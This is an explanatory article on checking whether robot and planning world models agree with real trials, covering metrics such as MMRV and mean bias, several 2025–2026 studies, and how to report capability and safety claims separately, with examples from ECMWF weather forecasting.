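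4. **Measure success in the real environment.** Success inside the world model is no substitute, because the errors that mislead the planner can also make its plan appear to work. Use the same episodes for every model and enough of them to tell the models apart. Singh's corrected model succeeded in 94% of the near-goal episodes and the released one in 84%, but with 50 episodes that difference could still be chance (p = 0.06). Record how each plan failed as well. In the gridworld task with a hazard, the model with noise on the colour failed in 43 of 240 episodes. In 8 of them the agent ran out of time, and in 35 it walked into the hazard.

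## Checking a world model that stands in for real trials

A developer who replaces real trials with a world model needs the model's success rates to agree with those on the robot. To check this, researchers run the same policies in the model and on the robot and compare the results.

### Running the same policies twice

The studies differ in detail, but the usual procedure is:

1. Choose the policies, tasks and starting scenes, including some that the policies are likely to fail.
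2. Run each policy on the robot, save the first camera image, and record whether the task succeeded.
3. Start the world model from the same image and let the policy respond to the predicted images until the time runs out.
4. Label each predicted video as a success or a failure, ideally without knowing the real result.
5. Calculate each policy's success rate on the robot, R, and in the world model, P.

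Four measures are common for comparing the two sets of rates. Three of them are Pearson's correlation, the mean bias (the average of P − R) and the mean absolute error (the average of |P − R|). The fourth is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which Xuanlin Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 with SIMPLER, a set of physics simulations of real robot tasks. For n policies:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × 1{(Pᵢ < Pⱼ) ≠ (Rᵢ < Rⱼ)}

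The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the world model puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the evaluator finds the largest gap in real performance among the wrongly ordered pairs that include it, then averages these gaps over all policies. An average of zero means the world model ranks the policies correctly.

Suppose four policies have real success rates of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The table scores four invented world models.

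| World model | Predicted success rates | Correlation | MMRV | Mean bias | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low throughout | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 1 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Squeezed together | 0.72, 0.74, 0.76, 0.78 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Best two swapped | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Same for every policy | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | Undefined | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 |

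Correlation detects departures from a straight-line relationship but is unaffected by bias. MMRV detects a wrong order and weights it by the real difference in success, so misordering two nearly equal policies adds little to the score. Mean bias shows whether the model overestimates or underestimates success overall. Mean absolute error detects errors in either direction, but it can be small even when the order is wrong. The model that swaps the best two policies has the lowest absolute error in the table, yet it is the only one that would lead a developer to choose the second-best policy outright.

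### Google DeepMind's Veo study

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, December 2025) reports one of the larger checks of this kind. The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show, given a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. They checked it against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot policy on five tasks.

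The test on ordinary scenes used 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. Each simulated trial lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. Predicted success rates rose with real ones across the eight policies but were too low.

The team then tested scenes unlike those in the training data. An image-editing model changed the overhead camera image, a second version of Veo filled in the other three views, and the researchers rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. The four kinds of change were a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and a new object for the robot to handle. For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, predicted and real success across the kinds of change had a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. The world model correctly predicted that a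 new object would reduce success the most and the soft toys the least. The videos also showed that many failures with new objects happened because the robot reached for a familiar object instead, such as a banana when it was told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

These two figures describe one policy in different conditions, so they do not measure how well the world model ranks policies. The correlation is also based on only four kinds of change, and four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.86, positive or negative, 14% of the time. An MMRV of 0.06 means that the world model did not rank the four conditions perfectly. Swapping two conditions whose real success rates differ by 12 percentage points would produce that value.

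Choromanski and colleagues compared five policies within each kind of change. Agreement was strong for the cloth and the soft toys. With new objects, every policy had a low success rate, which made the policies harder to tell apart.

The researchers also used the world model to search for unsafe behaviour. They generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, and kept those in which the danger depended on what the policy did. In one simulated trial, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors on it. They repeated both scenes on the real robot with props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

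Repeating the simulated trials on a real robot matters because the world model also makes physical mistakes. It has trouble simulating contact, particularly with small objects, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere as the gripper touched something else. Without a real repetition, a developer could not be sure whether a simulated collision was a fault in the policy or in the video.

### Successes that never happened

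The Veo model underestimated success, but several other world models have overestimated it. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) trained a video model to stand in for a surgical robot. They compared six policies, three kinds each after half and full training, on four tasks with a needle and thread. Each policy had ten real trials per task. They simulated every trial three times from its real starting image, and two people labelled the videos.

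Across the 24 combinations of policy and task, the correlation was 0.72. The average MMRV was 0.13, and predicted success was 14 percentage points too high on average. In some videos, a needle snapped into a gripper that had missed it. Less often, the needle fell from a perfect grasp.

Zbinden and colleagues traced much of this overestimation to training data without failures. A version of the model trained only on successful trials overestimated success by 32.5 points, compared with 14 for the full model. The ranking measure hardly differed, with an average MMRV of 0.146 for that version and 0.129 for the full model.

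A simple calculation explains how this can happen. Suppose a world model shows every real success correctly but turns a fixed share f of failures into successes. Then:

P = R + f(1 − R)

If a world model misses a fraction f of the real failures, its predicted success rate rises in a straight line with the real rate for any f below 1. If f is 0.9, real success rates of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The correlation is still 1 and the MMRV is still 0, even though the model misses 90% of the failures. In practice, with only ten trials per policy, noise would often obscure such small differences.

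In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a world model from predicting false successes by training it on actions that should fail. They altered recorded robot movements so that, for example, the gripper would miss, and had the model predict what would happen. A second model, trained on human judgements of faulty videos, then penalised predictions in which an object rose with a gripper that had not grasped it. On 160 altered movements, this training reduced the share of videos with implausible interactions from 48% to 6%.

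On recorded movements, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard image score based on the average squared error per pixel, rose only slightly, from 22.7 to 23.1 decibels. That is about 9% less squared error. The two results come from different test sets, but they suggest that a developer who watched only pixel error could miss a large change in how objects behave.

Li and colleagues then compared DreamTrue with an earlier world model, Ctrl-World, on 240 trials. Four policies each attempted three two-armed tasks in two visual settings, with ten trials of each combination. The true outcomes came from a physics simulator, not a real robot.

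| World model | False successes (of 144 failures) | False failures (of 96 successes) | Correlation | Mean bias | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 26 | 13 | 0.86 | +5.4 points | 12.9 points |
| DreamTrue | 12 | 11 | 0.96 | +0.4 points | 7.1 points |

Ctrl-World often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. DreamTrue did so less than half as often. Its bias was almost zero because 12 false successes nearly cancelled 11 false failures, but about one outcome in ten was still wrong. Anyone with paired trials should therefore publish the counts of both kinds of error alongside the success rates.

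The test was also easier than a full simulated trial. Both world models received the complete sequence of actions that the policy had taken in the physics simulator. The policy never responded to a predicted image, so a small visual error could not change its next action.

### GigaWorld-1 and the risk of scoring the video

In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) let policies respond to predicted images. They built a benchmark, WMBench, from 2,989 robot recordings on eight tasks, and collected simulated trials from more than 100 teams in a public competition. The study's headline figure is 324,000 simulated rollouts, but these are short segments. A full trial chains together 20 to 30 of them, so the total is roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete trials.

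People scored the complete trials from 0 to 3, and a video could get a 2 or a 3 only if it had the same outcome as the real trial. Ma and colleagues then checked which automatic video scores predicted these human scores across the submitted models. The score for keeping objects recognisable from frame to frame had a correlation of 0.88 with the human score. The score for background stability had a correlation of −0.45, because a model can keep the background perfectly stable by ignoring the robot's actions and producing a still picture.

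Ma and colleagues checked the models directly against a real robot on four tasks: putting a banana in a basket, putting a bowl on a plate, folding paper boxes and pouring fries into a box. The competition models often overestimated success because they tended to generate plausible videos of the task working even when the actions were poor. GigaWorld-1's success rates were closer to the real ones. Ma and colleagues plot this agreement, but they give neither a correlation nor the number of policies when describing the test, so the result is hard to compare with the other studies.

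The best-known number from Ma and colleagues is GigaWorld-1's 14.9% improvement in "evaluator-alignment metrics". This is the rise in an average of six video scores, from 0.595 for a general video model to 0.683. The rise over the strongest existing model was 11.6%. One of the six scores, semantic alignment, had a correlation of only 0.11 with the human scores. A higher average is a reason to test a world model against real trials, but it doesn't measure how well the model agrees with them.

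### How much the correlations show

Physics simulators are a useful comparison because researchers have tested them in much the same way. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt real workspaces in a simulator to compare methods that teach robots from videos of people. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) generated simulated scenes automatically from a single video.

| Study | Stand-in | Comparison | Correlation | MMRV |
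|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | World model | One policy, four kinds of changed scene | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| Zbinden and colleagues | World model | Six policies, four tasks | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Li and colleagues | World model (checked against a physics simulator) | Four policies, six task settings | 0.96 | – |
| Xiao and colleagues | Physics simulator | Four training methods, four tasks | 0.89 | 0.06 |
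| Ranawaka and colleagues | Physics simulator | Five types of policy, seven tasks | 0.91 | 0.018 |

The table does not show which approach is best, since the policies, tasks and real success rates all differ. Xiao and colleagues trained one policy on simulated robot data and another on real robot data, then compared their success rates. This comparison tests the training methods, because they did not run the same policy in both simulation and reality.

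Combining several tasks in one correlation can also make a world model look better at choosing policies than it is. Suppose policies X and Y attempt an easy task and a hard one:

| Task | Policy | Real success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | X | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Easy | Y | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Hard | X | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Hard | Y | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The correlation over all four rows is 0.96, even though the world model ranks the worse policy higher on both tasks. The correlation is high because the model correctly predicts which task is harder. The correlations of 0.96 for DreamTrue and 0.89 for H2RBench also combine tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the agreement. Zbinden and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each task. The average was 0.71, almost the same as the combined figure, but the correlations ranged from 0.47 for handing over the needle to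 0.84 for tying a knot.

Small numbers of real trials make the ranking itself uncertain. If two policies both succeed half the time, their success rates in ten trials each will differ by about 18 percentage points on average, just by chance. MMRV is calculated as if that gap were real, so a value of 0.13 from ten trials per policy could come partly from chance variation in the robot trials. An evaluator should resample the trials to see how much MMRV varies.

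Good agreement on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier physics-based system, PolaRiS, as evidence that simulation reliably indicates how policies compare on real robots. But when Ranawaka and colleagues tried PolaRiS on their own tasks, without adapting the policies to the simulator, its average correlation was at most 0.32, more than 0.59 below SimFoundry's. Ranawaka and colleagues developed SimFoundry, so their comparison calls for some caution, but a gap that large is a good reason to repeat the check on the tasks one cares about.

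### Four policies with rare harm

All these studies compare success rates, but a trial can succeed and still cause harm. For example, a robot told to close the laptop completes the task even if it closes the laptop on the scissors.

In this hypothetical case, the world model underestimates the success rate of each of the four policies from the first example by 0.1 and never predicts harm.

| Policy | Real success | Predicted success | Real harm | Predicted harm |
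|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0 |

The four measures are then:

| Measure | Success | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1 | Undefined |
| MMRV | 0 | 0.014 |
| Mean bias | −0.1 | −0.006 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.1 | 0.006 |

The world model missed every harmful trial, but three of the four measures for harm look excellent. The fourth, correlation, is undefined because the predictions do not vary, and a report might leave it out.

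MMRV is small because it uses the gaps between the policies' real rates, which are small. Policy 4 causes the most harm, but the world model does not rank it above the others. Its real rate differs from those of policies 1, 2 and 3 by 0.019, 0.020 and 0.018. Policy 4 contributes zero because the formula counts a tied prediction only against the policy with the lower real rate. MMRV is the average over the four policies, 0.057/4 = 0.014.

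A world model that ranked the four policies by harm in the reverse of their true order would have an MMRV of only 0.019, compared with 0.25 for a complete reversal on success. Dividing each actual MMRV by its worst possible value gives 0 for success and 0.74 for harm, which makes the failure easier to see.

A developer who trusted the success ranking would choose policy 4. Over 10,000 tasks, policy 4 would complete 1,000 more tasks than policy 3 but cause 180 more harmful trials. The choice is right only if avoiding one harmful trial is worth less than about 5.6 completed tasks. That may be true when the harm is a dropped banana, but not when it is an injured hand.

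The real trials might not reveal the problem either. With 80 real trials of each policy, as in the ordinary scenes of the Veo study, there is a 16% chance that none of the four policies causes any harm. With ten trials each, the chance is 79%. If no harm occurred, the evaluator would record a harm rate of zero for all four policies, and the world model's predictions would appear perfect.

Automatic labelling adds another difficulty. Ma and colleagues trained a model to score videos, and its scores matched human scores exactly on 88% of them. That may be accurate enough for comparing success rates. But policy 1 causes harm in only ten of 10,000 trials, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless videos would raise about 100 false alarms.

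### Which claims the checks can support

A developer who only needs to rank policies can reasonably defend using a biased world model, because a constant bias doesn't change the ranking. Zbinden and colleagues wanted to find the most promising policy before testing it on the surgical robot, where people must reset the scene after every trial. They still consider a final real test essential. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a policy and time for 200 real trials. Testing every version allows ten trials each. If the world model can reliably pick out the best five, each of those gets 40 trials, which halves the standard error of its success rate.

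This is a good argument as long as real trials follow and the policies are similar to those in the original check. It is weaker if the developer trains new policies inside the world model, because they may learn to exploit predicted successes that would not happen in reality, much as a planner selects plans that a model overvalues. The argument also applies only to the outcome that the evaluator ranked. In the four-policy example, the ranking by success is perfect, but the policy ranked first is the most harmful.

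**Estimating success.** Correlation and MMRV are not enough here, because the bias matters. If the predictions are consistently 0.1 too low, the developer can add 0.1, but should estimate that correction from other policies on the same kind of task. No general correction exists, since the Veo model underestimated success and the surgical model overestimated it. A constant correction would also fail for a world model that turns a fixed share f of failures into successes. With f at 0.2, the model would overestimate a real success rate of 0.2 by 16 percentage points and a rate of 0.9 by only 2.

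The Veo study supports using a world model to find examples of harm well. Reproducing a generated failure once in a real trial is enough to show that a policy can hit somebody's hand, even if the scene is not typical. But the share of generated scenes that end in harm does not estimate the harm rate in use, because the researchers chose scenes that contained hazards.

**Limiting the rate of harm.** None of these studies supports a claim that harm is rarer than some stated rate. Suppose each real trial has a simulated twin with the same starting scene. Every harmful real trial is either one in which the world model also predicted harm or one in which it did not, so:

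Real harm rate ≤ rate of predicted harm + rate of real harm that the world model missed

A developer can easily run many simulated trials, and so estimate the rate of predicted harm very precisely. But the developer needs real trials to estimate the rate of harm that the world model misses. If n paired trials contain no missed harm, the upper limit on that rate is still about 3/n at 95% confidence, the same limit that n harmless real trials would give without a world model.

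Even 1,600 real trials of a single policy would leave a limit of about 0.19%, nearly twice the harm rate of policy 1. A million simulated trials would not lower it. The developer can still use the world model to make real trials more productive by first testing the scenes it predicts are dangerous. For scenes that look safe, the limit depends on how many real trials the developer runs there.

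## Reporting results for capability and for safety

Scores from testing a world model will often conflict. If developers chose one score beforehand for a good reason, its result should stand, but the conflict should affect what they publish alongside it and how much they claim.

A capability claim is about how well a model does in a particular use compared with a stated reference, while a safety claim is about how often and how badly the model fails, with an upper bound. The two need separate evidence. For example, forecaster G had one false alarm in 1,000 cases. Its skill relative to a forecast of 0 every time is 0.70 on MAE and 0.10 on MSE. A user whose losses are proportional to the error could fairly claim that G is much better than no forecast. But the true rate of such false alarms could be as high as 0.47%, and the data put no limit on their size.

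A smaller sample may also make the estimated skill in a capability claim too high or too low, but it always raises the upper bound on failures in a safety claim.

### One headline score, fixed in advance

Developers who name one score before seeing the results cannot switch to a more flattering one afterwards. Suppose they compare a new model with an equally good old one on ten independent scores, each with a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing the new model to be better. The chance that at least one score does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. Scores from the same cases are usually positively correlated, which lowers this chance, but developers who can also choose the task, threshold and reference have far more than ten options. A shared headline score also lets readers compare models from different teams and years.

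Developers have to specify a metric's formula as well as its name. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines MMRV by positions in the ranking, whereas the original formula uses differences in real success. For the earlier world model that swapped the best two of four policies, MMRV is 0.05 under the original formula and 0.25 under the 2026 one.

The case for a headline score is strong for capability claims, but a single average cannot put an upper bound on how often a model fails. Developers may tune their models to a public score, so Yu and colleagues recommend hidden tasks and policies.

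### A profile of scores

Wang and colleagues, whose gridworld experiments showed that total error can be a poor guide to planning success, make four recommendations:

- Report the error over several steps for each part of the state, ordered by its relevance to the task.
- Measure the relevant error for the task, planner and planning depth in use. The best model for looking one move ahead may not be the best for four.
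- Compare model designs at the same total error.
- Measure error at the events that decide whether a plan works.

They also advise evaluators to state which parts of a prediction the planner reads.

The third recommendation, to match models on total error, is the weakest. Wang and colleagues say that matching makes gains reflect the design rather than where the error falls. But models with equal total error can still differ in where it falls, as their own pair with 97% and 37% success did. A buyer also wants to compare models with any difference in total error included. The advice on critical events is more useful, because following it would have revealed the missed key pickup, which the averages did not show.

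Reporting a profile of several scores gives developers more room to pick a flattering one if they choose after seeing the results. They can prevent this by fixing the list of scores, the thresholds and the reference in advance, naming the score that decides the capability claim, and publishing every score. Ten required scores leave less room for selection than one score that each developer is free to choose. Developers can still add a score afterward if they label it as a late addition.

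Another objection is that figures for rare failures are noisy. Suppose one model fails badly in three of 1,000 trials and another in one. If their true failure rates were equal and low, a split at least this uneven would occur about 62% of the time, so the counts are not a good basis for deciding which model is better. Three failures in 1,000 trials still put an upper bound of about 0.78% on the failure rate. Leaving the counts out would not remove the noise, because a few large errors make the MSE noisy too.

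### Decision results in place of prediction scores

If a model is meant to choose actions, developers could report how good its choices were and leave out prediction error. One argument for this is that models with similar one-step errors can differ substantially in regret, which is how much worse the chosen action sequence turns out than the best one available. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) demonstrates this with 300 sequences for each start-goal pair.

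Yu and colleagues object to "claim/evidence mismatch", in which developers use video quality or prediction error to support a claim about decisions. They ask developers to state the tasks, policies, actions, time horizon and use for which they recommend a model. They also propose an "exploitability gap", the return that the model predicts for a policy optimised inside it, minus the policy's real return. The gap was 30 − 0 = 30 for the planner that relied on G and 20 − 10 = 10 for the planner that relied on E. The planner that relied on E had a positive gap even though it chose one of the best plans, so developers should report regret alongside the gap.

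Yu and colleagues keep prediction scores for diagnosis and recommend their own eight-level profile, which runs from visual plausibility to better decisions. If a leaderboard needs one number, they suggest multiplying a weighted average of the higher levels by three pass/fail gates, so that failing any gate gives a score of zero. The gates cover the response to actions, the prediction of outcomes and the evaluation of policies. For a safety claim, developers would need to add a gate for harm, since Yu and colleagues say that average improvement is not enough in safety-critical uses.

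The AI company Reka puts decisions first in a public benchmark. In Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a world model predicts the total reward of five action sequences from the same starting point, and a fixed rule picks the one with the highest prediction. Reka has already run all five in the actual environment, such as an Atari game or a simulated robot task. Four are plausible variations and one is random. The main score is:

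Normalized regret = (best reward − reward of the chosen sequence) / (best reward − reward of the random sequence)

In Reka's example, a robot arm has to press a button, and five sequences of movements earn 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33. Choosing the second-best gives a regret of (620 − 272)/(620 − 33) = 0.59. Reka describes a score of 1 as no better than random, meaning the random sequence of movements rather than a random choice among the five. Choosing among the five at random would give an average regret of 0.58, so a model that always chose the second-best would do slightly worse than guessing. A report should include the score for guessing for comparison.

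A planner with only five choices is also unlikely to find a rare large error. If the model greatly overvalues 0.1% of plans, a set of five contains one of them 0.5% of the time. Reka acknowledges that the test does not cover long tasks in which an agent reacts to what happens. Reka's description of the benchmark gives no confidence interval and no figure for the worst decisions. An average regret of 0.01 could mean that every choice was slightly wrong, or that one in 100 was as bad as random movement.

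A bad decision may not be due to the world model's predictions. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) splits regret into two parts, only one of which depends on those predictions. Suppose the chosen plan leaves an object 9 cm from its target. With perfect predictions, the planner's cost function would have picked a plan that left it 7 cm away, but the best available plan would have left it 2 cm away. Of the 7 cm of regret, 2 cm come from the predictions and 5 cm from the cost function, so a better world model would not reduce those 5 cm.

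A capability claim about planning should rest on decision results, because they measure what the user gets. Developers still need prediction scores to find the cause of a bad result and to judge whether a good one will last. Reka accepts part of this argument and reports reward-prediction error as a second score, because a model can choose well by luck.

### How ECMWF reports large errors

ECMWF has published both average scores and a measure of large errors for years. Haiden, Ben Bouallegue and Janousek (2019), in *Fraction of large forecast errors in global NWP*, explain that for some users the frequency of large errors matters at least as much as the average. A group of experts advising the centre had recommended the measure, which Haiden, Richardson and colleagues, in *ECMWF introduces two additional headline scores*, describe. The calculation has four steps:

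1. Take the ensemble's temperature forecasts for five days ahead, at weather stations more than 30° from the equator.
2. Calculate the CRPS of each forecast against the station's observation.
3. Find the percentage of cases in which the CRPS exceeds 5 K (5 °C).
4. Average the result over 12 months.

*Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) shows that the percentage of large errors has fallen from about 7% to 3% in 20 years. Large errors are about twice as common in winter as in summer. For wind, ECMWF uses a threshold of 4 m/s, chosen to give a similar percentage. Large wind errors have fallen from just under 4% to 3% in recent years.

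The measure's weaknesses are that it counts errors of 6 K and 30 K equally and that it is not a proper score. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the sky clears and the temperature falls to −20 °C, and a 90% chance that cloud keeps it at −2 °C.

| Stated chance of clear sky | CRPS if cloudy | CRPS if clear | Average CRPS | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest) | 0.18 K | 14.58 K | 1.62 K | 10% |
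| 50% | 4.5 K | 4.5 K | 4.5 K | 0% |

The forecaster eliminates large errors by exaggerating the risk, but this nearly triples the average CRPS. Publishing the average alongside the large-error measure, as ECMWF does, would reveal the problem. The large-error measure works as a supplement to the average, but it would be a poor training target.

A single percentage for most of the world also doesn't show where the errors occur. Haiden (2026) reports in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* that ECMWF's five-day temperature forecasts in 2025 had an RMSE of 4.74 K in Siberia and 2.74 K in the US Midwest. Siberian temperatures were only 20% more variable than those in the Midwest, but some of the winter errors in Siberia were very large.

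ECMWF also addresses the objection about selective reporting by showing a consistent set of charts in its reports from year to year. The reports also compare its forecasts with those from ERA5, a system that doesn't change. The average error in the position of tropical cyclones three days ahead recently reached a record low of just under 150 km, but relative to ERA5 it has been roughly constant for several years. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues therefore attribute the record partly to a more predictable season.

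### What developers of world models report

ECMWF also reports large errors for AIFS, its learned weather model. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS typically reduces errors by 5–15% compared with the physics-based model. They also report that it predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better but generally has larger errors in their intensity, because it makes the storms too weak. Haiden's 2026 slides show that the AIFS ensemble typically has 10–20% fewer large temperature errors in winter outside the tropics, but is not always better in Europe. ECMWF's public list of known problems with the ensemble includes false temperature and pressure patterns that can appear under high ground in forecasts more than ten days ahead.

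Results on rare failures are harder to find for many other world models. The table includes NVIDIA's Cosmos Predict 2.5 and Meta's V-JEPA 2, two models from the survey by Yu and colleagues.

| Model or benchmark | Capability results | Results on rare failures or harm |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS | Average error against a physics-based model | Share of large errors, cyclone intensity, known problems |
| Veo robot simulator | Agreement with real success rates | Examples of unsafe behaviour, but no basis for an upper limit |
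| Cosmos Predict 2.5 | Video quality, geometry and pixel error | None in the survey |
| V-JEPA 2 | Planning success, distance from the goal, recognition accuracy | None in the survey |
| WorldModelGym | Regret and reward-prediction error | None in Reka's description |

The survey lists only representative measures, so NVIDIA and Meta may have published others. Still, Yu and colleagues found that many developers test whether a world model improves a robot's policy but judge the model itself mainly by image or video scores.

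Product announcements are harder to check. The claims on Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page concern realism and interaction. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, the company announced the model in October 2026 and says it can accurately simulate collisions and keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes. Neither claim includes an error rate for collisions. The company also says Genie 4 helps create "safe" simulations for training robots. Training in simulation avoids damage to real objects, but it isn't evidence that the resulting policy will be safe on a robot.

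### A short reporting template

The template below covers both capability and safety claims. The hypothetical world model predicts the peak force on fragile items as a robot packs them, and a force above 60 N counts as an event. The reference is the physics simulator the company already uses. Before the test, the developers decided to judge the capability claim by the planning result.

| Item | World model | Current simulator |
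|---|---|---|
| Use | Choosing among 200 packing plans | Same |
| Main prediction score: MSE in 2,000 moves | 30 N² | 50 N² |
| Skill against the simulator (95% interval) | 0.40 (0.22 to 0.57) | 0 |
| Bias | −0.2 N | +0.5 N |
| Squared error in the worst 1% | 60% | 8% |
| Detection of 25 events | 10 hits, 15 misses, 5 false alarms | 22 hits, 3 misses, 4 false alarms |
| Planning result: items packed undamaged in time | 470 of 500 | 445 of 500 |
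| Difference in planning result (95% interval) | +5 points (2 to 8) | – |
| Trials with damage | 4 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Upper limit on damage rate (95% confidence) | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Largest force in those trials | 95 N | 55 N |

The world model has a lower MSE than the simulator and a tiny bias, but it misses 15 of the 25 events, while the simulator misses only three. The world model's 15 misses and five false alarms are the 20 moves with its largest errors, and without them its MSE would be about 12 N².

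The developers can claim that the robot packs more items successfully with the world model than with the simulator, but not that the world model is as safe. The damage counts do not prove that it is less safe, because with equal damage rates all four cases would fall on the same side one time in eight. Still, the event results give good reason to suspect that it is less safe.

If the company accepts damage in at most 0.5% of jobs, neither system has met the standard. To meet it, the world model would need about 1,830 jobs in total, with no damage beyond the four cases already recorded. The developers could instead use the simulator to reject any plan with a predicted force above 60 N. That might combine the strengths of both systems, but the new system would need its own trials.

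### What disagreement should prompt

| Disagreement | What to check | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| High correlation, low skill | Scale and bias | The original skill, and the skill after recalibration on separate data |
| Good MAE, poor RMSE | The worst 1% of cases, including possible sensor faults | How many cases cause the gap |
| Lower MSE than the reference, but fewer events detected | Errors at the events and the warning threshold | Event counts, with no claim of better warnings |
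| Low prediction error, poor plans | Critical events, the search and the cost function | The planning result, with no claim of better planning |
| High prediction error, good plans | A larger search, other tasks and other planning depths | A claim limited to the planner and tasks tested |
| More success in the world model than on the robot | False successes in paired trials | The real success rate and the count of false successes |
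| Better average, but no adequate limit on harm | The number of independent real trials | A capability claim only |

Some disagreements between metrics need no investigation. Two forecasters may rank differently under MSE and MAE only because one reports means and the other medians. In that case, the ranking should be based on the metric that fits how the forecasts will be used.

Sometimes a disagreement shows that the developers planned to use the wrong score. A team might have chosen MAE and then learned that its users lose money only when a flood goes unpredicted. The team should still publish the MAE result, explain why MAE doesn't fit the use, and add a better score, stating that it chose the new score after seeing the data. It should test the model on new cases before making a firm claim based on the new score.
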